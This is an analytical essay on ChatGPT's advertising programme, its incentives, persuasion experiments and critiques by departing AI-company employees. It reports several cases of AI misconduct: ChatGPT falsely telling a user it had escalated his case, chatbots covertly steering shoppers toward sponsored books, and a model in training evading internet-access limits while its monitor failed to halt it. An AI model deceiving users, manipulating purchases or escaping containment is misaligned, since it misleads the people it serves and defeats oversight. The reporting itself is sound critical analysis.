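| Trust and experience come before revenue | OpenAI repeats the pledge | Not checkable |
| Logged-in American adults only | 89 countries, and logged-out users too | Changed, mostly as announced |
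| Ads at the bottom of answers | Also while ChatGPT creates an image | Changed, as announced |
| No ads near health, mental health or politics | The rule now refers to "personal health", and some health advertisers are eligible | Changed |

Most of the changes were to the programme's size and form, and OpenAI had said they were coming. On 9 February it wrote that it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. On 5 October, for example, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced ads that appear while ChatGPT creates an image and disappear when it is ready. By 10 November users were seeing the line "Here's an ad while we create your image", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). One user complained about a pet food ad in a conversation that had nothing to do with dogs, which is irritating but doesn't break any promise.

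Logged-out use creates a gap in the protection for children. In January OpenAI promised not to show ads in accounts that it knew or predicted to belong to someone under 18. A 15-year-old who opens ChatGPT without logging in has no account for OpenAI to assess. OpenAI says ads for logged-out users must be suitable for all ages, but children may still see them.

The change to the rule on health is more serious. In January OpenAI excluded ads near the topics of health and mental health. Its help page now excludes "personal health, mental health, or politics", and health and financial companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria. Ritendra Datta, one of the engineers who built the system, told AdExchanger that it is meant to distinguish people discussing their own mental health problems, who should see no ads, from people learning about mental illness in general, for whom an ad may be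 acceptable.

The January version was easier to apply because the system only had to recognise the subject. Now it has to infer why someone is asking. "What are the early signs of bipolar disorder?" could come from a psychology student or someone who hasn't slept for four days and is frightened. People often ask about a "friend" when they mean themselves. If the system infers the wrong reason, it puts an ad in the sort of conversation that Hitzig worried about.

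This is the closest OpenAI has come to confirming her prediction. It falls short of a broken promise, since the January rule applied "during our test" and OpenAI said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved. Datta also described only what the system may allow and gave no example of an ad that had run. But within a year, while its ad business was growing quickly, the company relaxed a limit on ads near a sensitive subject. Its principles did not prevent this because they never included the limit.

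Free users who accept ads get more messages than those who refuse them, along with tools such as image generation, so the first row of the table may seem too harsh. But OpenAI sets both limits, and it could produce the same difference by giving more to people who see ads or by giving less to people who don't. To tell which, one would have to compare the free plan's limits before and after February, allowing for the falling cost of running AI.

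### Who checks OpenAI's claims

In March, OpenAI claimed "no impact" on trust and reported that few people dismissed the ads. By 31 August it claimed only that the measures it tracks for trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", which could be true even if they had fallen. The company didn't name the measures or give figures in either post, so an outsider can't repeat the test. The independent data in Digiday's article, from firms such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb, cover spending and reach, so they can't confirm or refute a claim about trust.

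OpenAI could test the claim properly by withholding ads from a random group of free users for six months and publishing both groups' answers to the same questions about trust. Outside researchers can't assign ads this way, but they could survey people in a country before and after ads arrive and compare the change with the change in a country that still has none. Other news about OpenAI would make those results hard to interpret.

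The independence of ChatGPT's answers matters more and is just as hard to check. By default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ad below its answer. A user can share the ad and ask about it, and OpenAI states that advertisers don't influence the replies. This makes crude interference unlikely, but it doesn't resolve the concern in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't tell whether OpenAI has adjusted the model's training to favour a product. The centre also interprets Simo's remark about going "beyond static messages and links" as a hint of ads within answers, though her example was milder, an ad that opens a separate chat.

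Outsiders could at least look for a large bias. They could ask ChatGPT the same thousand shopping questions every month and record which brands it recommends. If brands began to appear more often soon after they started advertising, and similar brands that didn't advertise did not, that would suggest bias. It wouldn't prove it, because companies often advertise when they launch a good product, and ChatGPT might recommend the product because it is good. If nothing changed, the test could still have missed a small bias or one limited to particular users.

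In May Shomair told The AI Ad Economy that OpenAI had no real-time bidding, but Magnite and PubMatic, with which OpenAI has deals, both run real-time auctions for ad space on websites and apps. Sellers in such auctions commonly tell bidders something about the page and the person viewing it, which would be a problem if the page were a private conversation. According to Infobae, OpenAI's own system still controls where and when each ad appears, so bidders should not need the conversation. The two companies handled a modest volume of OpenAI's ad business at first.

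### What binds the company

The five principles include no outside auditor or penalty, and OpenAI, which wrote them, can change them. According to Digiday, Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's advertising partnerships, said in October that the company would protect consumers' trust even at the expense of revenue. Shomair said that partners had asked for things OpenAI wouldn't do. His statement is some evidence that the principles have an effect inside the company, but he gave no examples and was speaking to the advertising industry about his own product.

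The promises have some force under American law because the FTC can bring a case over deceptive ones, as it did against Facebook. OpenAI would therefore run a legal risk if it secretly shared conversations while telling users that it keeps them private. The law is much less of an obstacle to a company that openly changes a promise before acting on the new version.

European law goes further by limiting what OpenAI may do regardless of its promises. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and OpenAI has chosen to ask for consent for personalised ads. People who refuse still see ads, but these are based on the current conversation and approximate location, not chat history or memory. People who agree can later withdraw their consent. As of late October, OpenAI's help page stated that personalised ads were not yet available in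 the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Digiday points out that Meta reached the same position only after years of resistance. Meta first argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data. The EU's top court ruled on Meta's legal basis that July, Norway banned the practice within weeks, and European regulators extended the ban in October. OpenAI deserves credit for starting from this position, though the law had left it few alternatives.

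Consent also offers only limited protection. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer, told Digiday that people on the cheaper plans might feel pressured to pay if they didn't want OpenAI to use their data for ads. The free option without ads reduces that pressure for people who can manage with fewer messages.

Elsewhere, it is unclear whether personalisation is on or off by default. In October, Digiday wrote that OpenAI uses signals from people's wider use of ChatGPT unless they switch personalisation off, but Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a prompt that asks users first. The rules may differ by country. The default matters because most people keep the default settings.

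### The people from Meta

The most senior people OpenAI has hired to run its ads used to work at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which some of Hitzig's readers may take as a bad sign. The AI Ad Economy reports that Awan and Shomair both worked there. AdExchanger adds that Shomair helped build Meta's ad business and joined OpenAI in December 2025, the month of the "code red". Simo also used to work at Meta.

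The hiring shows that OpenAI wanted a large ad business and chose people who knew how to build one. Few companies have built one for an audience as large as ChatGPT's, and Meta is among the most successful, so almost any firm with the same plan would have recruited there. The hiring may also help explain why OpenAI had a pixel, a Conversions API and custom audiences within six months, since Meta has tools with the same names. But it is weak evidence of whether these people will keep OpenAI's promises. Someone who watched Facebook lose its users' trust could have learned to avoid doing the same, or that advertisers stay even when it happens.

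### Ads and an assistant that buys things

On 2 December OpenAI extended "dots", an assistant that acts without waiting for instructions, to all Plus subscribers. In the United States it can also make purchases. In Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, Samir Ahmed, who leads the work, says his dot has learned that his wife likes matcha and which playgrounds suit his two-year-old, and that it suggests a family outing each Sunday.

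OpenAI told Digiday that it doesn't use information from dots to target ads, and that it was concentrating on the assistant "before considering how ad placements could appear", which leaves open the possibility of adding them later. A paid suggestion from a dot would be hard to reconcile with answer independence, because the suggestion is the answer. A label would help, but would be little use to someone who had let the assistant make the purchase.

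Ads in dots would also reach people who pay $20 a month partly to avoid them. In January Simo wrote that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions would not include ads, and OpenAI repeats this on its help page. But in the fourth principle she promised only that OpenAI would always offer some way to avoid ads, including one paid plan without them. OpenAI could put ads in Plus and keep Pro ad-free, at several times the price, without breaking that promise.

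## Whether advertising gives a chatbot the incentives of a social feed

OpenAI's rules would need little checking if the company gained nothing by bending them. Facebook had a lot to gain from keeping people scrolling, because each extra minute brought in more ad money and cost the company almost nothing. A chatbot company has to pay for computing every time someone sends a message, so more use isn't automatically good for it.

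### What one more message is worth

For a chatbot or a feed, roughly:

gain from one more message = expected ad income + change in future income − computing cost

A message's expected ad income is the chance that it carries an ad times what such an ad earns on average. Future income changes if the message makes the person more or less likely to come back, subscribe or renew. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model with the same parts, in which a company decides at each question whether to show an ad. The company does best by showing one only when the ad earns more than the future income it puts at risk.

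The table below works through the formula for 100 people who each send ten more messages, or look at ten more posts in a feed. All the numbers are invented:

- One message or post in five carries an ad. Advertisers pay one cent per view or $2 per click.
- People click one ad in a thousand during small talk and one in a hundred when they are shopping.
- Computing costs 0.3 cents per chatbot message and 0.01 cents per post in the feed.
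- The extra use persuades one of the 100 people to stay for another month. That is worth $4 to the feed, 50 cents to the free chatbot (mostly because the person may subscribe later) and $12 to the subscription service.

| Business | Ad income | Future income | Computing cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, ads sold per view | $2.00 | $4.00 | $0.10 | +$5.90 |
| Chatbot, ads sold per view | $2.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | −$0.50 |
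| Chatbot, ads sold per click, small talk | $0.40 | $0.50 | $3.00 | −$2.10 |
| Chatbot, ads sold per click, shopping | $4.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | +$1.50 |
| Chatbot, flat subscription | $0 | $12.00 | $3.00 | +$9.00 |

Some of these numbers have a rough basis. New Street Research, an investment research firm, also assumes that a fifth of ChatGPT conversations carry ads this year, according to Digiday. It estimated about $5 per click but thinks that may be too high. OpenAI's August ad revenue of $83 million a month, spread over the 18 billion messages a week that users sent in mid-2025, comes to about $1 per thousand messages. OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per message, so the table shows how the incentives differ but not how large they are.

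The feed and the chatbot that sells ads per view each earn $2 from ads, but computing costs leave the chatbot with a small loss. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent may therefore cost it little at the moment. But if advertisers paid 1.25 cents per view, the chatbot would break even, and if computing also fell to 0.1 cents per message, a thousand messages would earn a profit of $1.50. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Models that are cheaper to run would make long chats more attractive to an ad-funded company, though the price OpenAI charges business customers isn't the cost of a free chat.

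*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. In the model, when computing gets cheaper, the company improves the service and shows some users fewer ads, because each ad now detracts from a more valuable service. Its total ad revenue can still rise, since a better chatbot makes each remaining ad worth more.

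### Influence and habit

When advertisers pay per click, the company makes money on shopping conversations but loses it on small talk. It can then gain more by making ads more effective than by making conversations longer. At a click rate of 1 per cent, a thousand shopping messages bring in $4 and cost $3. Raising the rate to 1.5 per cent adds $2 in ad income with no extra messages, while earning the same $2 immediately from longer conversations would take another 2,000 shopping messages. Payment per purchase works the same way, except that the person also has to buy something. Most of OpenAI's ad campaigns now use payment per click or bidding for outcomes such as purchases, so minutes of use are a poor guide to what the company gains.

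The subscription row has the largest gain in the table, without any ads. All of that gain comes from renewals, so a subscription company profits from habit even though it loses $3 on the extra messages. An ad-funded company also profits from habit, but less per person. In August, OpenAI's ads brought in about eight cents a month per weekly user, far less than the company earns when a subscriber renews.

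A small experiment suggests how a company without ads might act on this. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a trial at an American start-up that plans trips with OpenAI's models and sells subscriptions. The 282 users in the trial got a chatbot that was told to be enthusiastic, told to be neutral, or given no instructions about tone. People wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version. Both versions with instructions sold more subscriptions than the one without, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the sales. With so few users, the differences might not hold up in a larger trial. Still, the start-up could change its customers' behaviour with a line or two of instructions they never saw.

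Parmy Olson's January column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, gives more weight to time spent. She notes that an 8 per cent rise in engagement at Meta in the second quarter of 2025 came with a 22 per cent rise in ad revenue, and argues that small changes to a chatbot's charm could pay off in the same way. But 8 per cent more minutes alone would raise ad revenue by 8 per cent. The further 13 per cent rise must have come from more users, more ads or higher prices. Her worry about charm applies better to return visits, which are valuable to a chatbot company even when long conversations are not.

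### How far search advertising fits

On these numbers, ChatGPT's ads look more like Google's than Facebook's, as Fidji Simo claimed, because a quick click earns more than a long conversation.

Matching an ad to what someone wants is harder in a chat than in a search, because people often don't type anything that resembles a product search. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers handle this in Copilot, the company's chatbot. In one example, someone asks for a warm beach holiday at Christmas with a direct flight from Heathrow, looks at the suggestions and then types "Anything not in the Caribbean." Like ChatGPT's orchestrator, the ad system then writes its own searches, such as one for holidays on the Indian Ocean.

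Another model first decides whether an ad would be helpful or intrusive. In training, this model gets 1 point for a right decision, loses 1 for missing a suitable moment and loses 2 for showing an ad at an unsuitable one. If *p* is the probability that an ad is suitable, showing it scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and withholding it scores (1 − *p*) − *p*, so showing the ad is better when *p* is above 0.6. With equal penalties the threshold would be 0.5. Microsoft's heavier penalty for intrusive ads therefore raises the required confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, although fixed rules also block ads in some conversations. Even with this safeguard, the new system showed ads far more often than before in a live A/B test, raising ad coverage by 74 per cent and revenue per thousand views by 22 per cent.

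ChatGPT's ads also sell less than Google's. Digiday cites a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that each visit from a ChatGPT ad brought American shops $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Only 0.37 per cent of the ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17 per cent for Google. Advertisers report problems with tracking ChatGPT's ads, which may account for some of the gap. But if people who click on ads in ChatGPT are less ready to buy, OpenAI can close the gap by finding people who are more ready, as Google mostly does. It can also make people more ready to buy, which is easier for a chatbot that they ask for advice.

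### How easily users can leave

If ChatGPT's ads became annoying or manipulative, people could use Claude or Gemini instead. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, competition pushes companies towards showing fewer ads, and companies that show many earn more at first but lose users and potential subscribers later. Going back to ad-free answers doesn't fully recover these losses. The results rest partly on the researchers' assumptions that people who see many ads tend to leave and that nobody who leaves comes back. The simulations can therefore show what would happen if ads drove users away, but they don't test whether ads have that effect.

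In one respect, leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving Facebook, because the user doesn't lose touch with friends who stay. Users can also try another service without giving up the old one. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked the web use of 945 American households that had used ChatGPT without logging in, before and after ChatGPT gave them access to web search, and compared them with 429 households that used Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but the study detected no overall fall in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. People used ChatGPT in addition to search engines. This is good for competition, because someone who distrusts ChatGPT's shopping advice can take that one question elsewhere. But it also shows that people can keep their old habits after an alternative arrives.

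The more a chatbot remembers about a user, the harder it is for her to leave. Suppose someone has spent a year telling ChatGPT about her diabetes, her budget and what her children refuse to eat. A rival couldn't plan meals for her as well until she had explained all of this again. If that would take three hours, she may put up with quite a few ads before switching. The company can also use the stored history to choose ads that suit her, so the users whom advertisers can target best may also be the ones who would lose most by leaving.

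This hold is weaker than Facebook's, and rules that let people move their history to another service would weaken it further. A person could also rebuild much of that history by asking the old chatbot for a summary and giving it to the new one.

### Advertising's share of OpenAI's income

Ads bring in about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which may seem too little to shape the company. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August. OpenAI told investors that its total revenue in September was running at almost $50 billion a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

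The figures are uncertain. OpenAI had earlier indicated annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion for the same month, which would make advertising's share 1.4 per cent. Reuters' source said the gap came mainly from an attempt to match how Anthropic counts its sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) also gives the lower figure. A run rate can also mislead because it usually multiplies one month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. If ads had earned $83 million in each month of that quarter, their share would have been 2.5 per cent.

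Ads make up a larger share of the revenue from people who see them than of OpenAI's total revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that business customers already provide most of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Only about 100 million people, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, PYMNTS reported from accounts of an investor presentation. The other 91.5 per cent bring in no subscription money, so ads are the main way to earn money from them directly. A manager who runs the free service will therefore see ads as most of its income, even if they are a tiny share of the company's revenue.

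OpenAI also wants the share to grow. Its target of $100 billion from ads in 2030 is twice the company's entire run rate in September. In EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026), the analyst Nate Elliott called the 2026 target of $2.5 billion "all but impossible". If OpenAI had earned about $210 million from ads by the end of August, it would need roughly $570 million in each of the remaining four months, seven times its August pace. EMARKETER expects advertisers to spend only $5.41 billion on chatbot ads in the United States in 2030.

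If that forecast is right, ads may well stay a minor part of OpenAI's income, as Simo predicted, which would limit how much income the company could lose by keeping its promises. But a target can influence managers whether or not they reach it, and a team far behind its target has more reason to look for rules it can relax. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, so it can hardly ignore a new source of income.

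### Would lost trust cost more than ads earn?

OpenAI has a commercial reason to be careful, because people who stop trusting ChatGPT won't pay for it. If each subscriber brings in $12 a month after computing costs, as in the table, then $1 billion of annual ad revenue is worth about as much as 7 million subscribers, or 7 per cent of OpenAI's paying customers. If ads earned that much but drove away more subscribers than that, OpenAI would lose money. Ads could also add subscribers, since some people subscribe to avoid them.

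Surveys suggest that many people dislike ads in chatbots' answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 64.6 per cent of whom called such ads unacceptable. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI assistants, which Ji and colleagues cite, 27 per cent said they would be less willing to use personalisation if ads arrived. The first survey is tiny, and both record what people said rather than what they did. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive ads reduced people's engagement, but also that people liked a plan with ads as a compromise between a free service and an expensive one.

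Ji and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qin and others in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed that a product they had asked for was an advertisement, because the AI seemed less neutral. If honest labels reduce trust and hidden persuasion doesn't, a company that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to hide the persuasion. It therefore matters whether people can tell when a chatbot is selling them something.

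### An experiment with 2,012 readers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with American adults who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

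The task had five versions. The table shows the share of people who chose a sponsored book, which would be about 20 per cent by chance. The last column shows how well they identified the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
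| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same without labels, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the rise from 22.4 to 26.8 per cent could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a very large effect. It persuaded them more by adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly than by inventing virtues for the sponsored books, which was rare. The labels may have done so little because marking a book as sponsored doesn't reveal that the chatbot has been unfair to its competitors. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people, so that comparison is less reliable than the others.

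The low scores for noticing may partly reflect the wording of the question. The researchers asked people whether they had perceived bias, and someone who saw a clear label might reasonably have said no. But the version with hidden promotion had no labels, and fewer than 15 per cent of people reported any bias there, even though the chatbot led them to choose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

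It is less clear that the readers were worse off. The researchers offered everyone a dollar instead of the book, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them was about 5 percentage points lower in the three versions with persuasion. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people. Another explanation is that the chatbots' sponsored books came from the five closest matches to each request, so people who followed the advice still got the kind of book they wanted. Steering someone to the wrong mortgage would do more damage, but the experiment covered only a single shopping session for books that cost $10 or less.

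None of the five versions matches ChatGPT's ads, which are labelled and kept outside the answer. The chatbot with neutral descriptions comes closest, but it put unlabelled sponsored books among its own recommendations. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that ChatGPT's current ads steer people strongly. It does suggest that OpenAI would gain by breaking its rule if advertisers paid for each purchase, because moving from neutral descriptions to open persuasion would more than double sponsored sales, from 27 to 61 per 100 shoppers.

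### Persuasion without an ad

Other tests have used language models in place of shoppers, so they show what chatbots will do rather than how people respond. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. It came close to reproducing the study's main estimate, and found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table. That defence helps people who suspect something, but most people in the book experiment suspected nothing.

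A chatbot could also steer people by choosing what to ask them. Suppose someone wants a phone, and the sponsored model has a great battery and a poor camera. If the chatbot asks only how long the battery needs to last, it can recommend the sponsored phone without lying. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 invented shopping cases, with a language model making the final choice. The model chose the sponsored product in 16 cases after neutral questions and in 28 after slanted ones. The sponsored product was not the best choice in any of the 12 additional cases. Because the test used so few cases and no human shoppers, it shows that the method can work but not how large its effect would be.

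Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, rank methods of advertising through generative AI by how hard they are to see. Naming a product is the most visible, followed by framing a subject in a certain way, directing people towards an action and gradually changing what they like. In May 2026, they found no publicly documented system that auctioned places inside the text of answers. The big companies kept labelled ads visually separate from the answer, although Google allowed some inside its AI search summaries. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), however, describes a working research chatbot that uses people's current and earlier conversations to choose products and works them into its replies.

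### Facebook's incentives and the new ones

Chatbot companies that sell ads share Facebook's incentives to bring people back every day and to collect personal information. They would have the first incentive even without ads, because subscriptions reward habit at least as strongly. Like Facebook and search companies, they are also tempted to show more ads and make the labels less obvious.

Social media's incentive to keep people using the product for as long as possible applies only weakly to chatbots while each message is expensive to answer. Facebook's incentive to provoke users hardly applies at all. An angry comment on Facebook was free content that could bring dozens of other people back to argue, but a ChatGPT conversation is normally private, so making one person angry doesn't give anyone else a reason to open the app.

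The most important new incentive is to sell influence over a chatbot's advice. People ask ChatGPT which shoes to buy, whereas few asked Facebook, and payment per purchase makes the answer valuable to advertisers. OpenAI's rule that ads must not influence answers is the main thing preventing it from earning that income, so the rule matters more than the company's promise about time spent.

Selling both ads and subscriptions gives a company a further incentive to show ads, which could hurt even people who never see one. In the model by Ji and colleagues, ads make the cheaper plans less useful, so the company can charge customers on the best plan more for the same ad-free service. The ads help some people who would otherwise have had no useful service, but hurt those on the middle and top plans. A moderate limit on ads can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit,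 because a ban also removes the money that pays for the basic service. The model assumes the company has no competitors, but OpenAI has several, and their cheaper plans would limit how far it could let its own get worse.

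## What a resignation shows, and what other departing employees said

Outsiders can't check several of OpenAI's advertising promises, so they have good reason to listen to people who have worked there. Zoë Hitzig is one of many employees who have left AI companies and criticised them in public. These employees left for different reasons, and only some were worried about engagement or advertising, but news coverage often treats their departures as a single story. Scripps News, for example, reported Hitzig's resignation alongside Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic, as signs that commercial pressure might be outweighing safety.

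### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or object from within, which he called voice. A shopper who changes brands uses exit, and a party member who argues at a meeting uses voice.

Managers learn very little from exit alone. If ten engineers resign in a month, something is probably wrong, but it could be the pay, the hours or the product. Hitzig resigned and also published her reasons. Hirschman also saw a danger in exit, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have objected most forcefully had they stayed.

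Managers also listen more carefully to people who might leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that employees held a stake in the company that stood to be worth millions of dollars if it carried on as a commercial start-up. So OpenAI's most effective threat of exit restored the chief executive leading its commercial expansion. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined in, and one economist acting alone did not have that power over the company's ads.

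### How much a resignation proves

A resignation is good evidence of sincerity if the person loses a lot by leaving, since few people would give up their salary and colleagues over a policy they didn't care about. Hitzig, though, had her Harvard post to fall back on and soon joined Anthropic. Leaving may have been harder for people with fewer options.

Sincere people can still be wrong. A former employee's opinion deserves extra weight when she worked close to the problem and can describe what she saw. Hitzig worked on pricing, so her opinion deserves some extra weight on incentives, but less on the ads themselves.

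Counting resignations doesn't help much either. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees has made promises about advertising. If the promises are likely to fail, 30 per cent of the staff expect them to, compared with 15 per cent if the promises are sound. If one in 200 of these worried employees resigns in public each year, there will be about six public resignations a year in the first case and three in the second, so at least one is almost certain either way. Six would be stronger evidence of a problem than three, but the number could also double because a rival had started hiring. The reasons people give are therefore more useful than the number who resign.

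The people who stay may simply disagree with those who left. In June 2024, Platformer wrote that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. But some may be afraid to speak, as the Times's anonymous sources were. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information with outside security organisations. According to Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the dismissals revived complaints that the company silences internal criticism. Even if OpenAI's accusation is justified, other employees could conclude that talking to outsiders is risky.

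People also often question why these employees speak up only after helping to build what they criticise. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* answers that their share of the blame doesn't make them wrong, since insiders know the weak points best. That is a fair answer if they say what those weak points are.

### Haugen's documents and Hitzig's essay

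Frances Haugen backed her claims with Facebook's own documents. Journalists could examine them and Facebook could dispute them, so people could learn from the memo about Zuckerberg and the ranking fix without trusting her motives. She chose which documents to copy, however, so they may not have been representative.

Hitzig relied on material that was already public. Besides the FTC's case against Facebook and the report about daily users, she cited psychiatrists' accounts of "chatbot psychosis" and wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, according to bzh.life's *Дослідниця OpenAI звільнилася з компанії через запуск реклами в ChatGPT*. Readers can check all of this without trusting her, so her resignation doesn't strengthen the evidence. She added an expert's judgement that the incentive to break the rules would be strong.

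Haugen described things that had already happened, whereas Hitzig made a prediction, which no document could have proved in February 2026. A document could still have supported it, for example a revenue forecast that depended on showing ads in conversations about illness. Hitzig may never have seen such a document, or she may have seen one and been unable to publish it.

### What the others said

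The table sorts six other critics by subject. The first four left AI companies, and the last two worked at earlier technology companies.

| Person | Former employer | Spoke in | Main concern | Comparison with social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | November 2025 | Chatbots trained to keep people coming back | None in her remarks to the Times |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | October 2025 | Users in distress and unproven safety claims | Only as a model for transparency reports |
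| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Values under pressure | None |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | October 2026 | Hurried, careless development | None; he compares AI with nuclear power and aviation |
| Tom Siegel | Google | September 2026 | Harm to children | Yes |
| Luca Belli | Twitter | November 2026 | Audits, privacy and incentives | Yes |

### Krueger and Adler on users' welfare

Krueger comes closest to Hitzig's complaint about engagement. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Her part in the Replika debate shows that she did not see these risks only in hindsight. But she was talking about training and dependence, not advertising. When she announced her resignation in May 2024, she asked OpenAI for better decision-making and more accountability and transparency.

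Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years. His public statement in January 2025 was about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him calling that race "a very risky gamble". His departure therefore isn't evidence about engagement, but two pieces he published later are.

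The first, on 2 October 2025, examined what happened to Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the conversation, with Brooks's permission. He reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely told him that it had done so and that people would review the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained that he was reporting psychological harm, he got another generic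 reply.

Adler asks companies to make chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, and to staff their support teams properly. He acknowledges that OpenAI gets an enormous number of messages and that many support workers aren't trained to deal with people in crisis. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it reveals a problem that usage figures would miss, because a month of intense conversation would register as a success.

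Later that month Adler wrote a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, about OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations. He had led the product safety team in spring 2021, when it found that a customer's role-playing game was producing sexual stories, some involving children. Users started some of these scenes, and the AI started others. Adler was less worried about erotica itself than about how attached users became to chatbots, and OpenAI lacked the tools to manage that attachment safely.

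Adler wanted proof of Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated mental health problems among ChatGPT users. He asked for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish similar reports on other safety matters. He also thought that laws might be necessary, because competing companies are tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress the same week. Adler rightly objected that they included no earlier figures for comparison. If 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in October, that could be a fall from 0.2 per cent in April or a rise from 0.02 per cent. OpenAI also reported that its models' replies had improved, which answers part of his objection but doesn't show whether fewer users were in distress.

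### Sharma and Robinson on values and safety culture

Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation the same day Hitzig resigned. In a letter on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. He also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. According to Tech Brew (2026), he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

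The letter gave no example of Anthropic acting against its values, and Futurism called it "painfully devoid of specifics". He asked for no specific reforms. His research on how chatbots can distort people's judgement bears directly on Hitzig's worries, but he didn't say in the letter that this was why he left. The letter also can't support a claim about advertising, since Anthropic carried no ads.

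Robinson was much more specific. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

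One of his examples was a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI tightened security, but later a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't stop the model automatically as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

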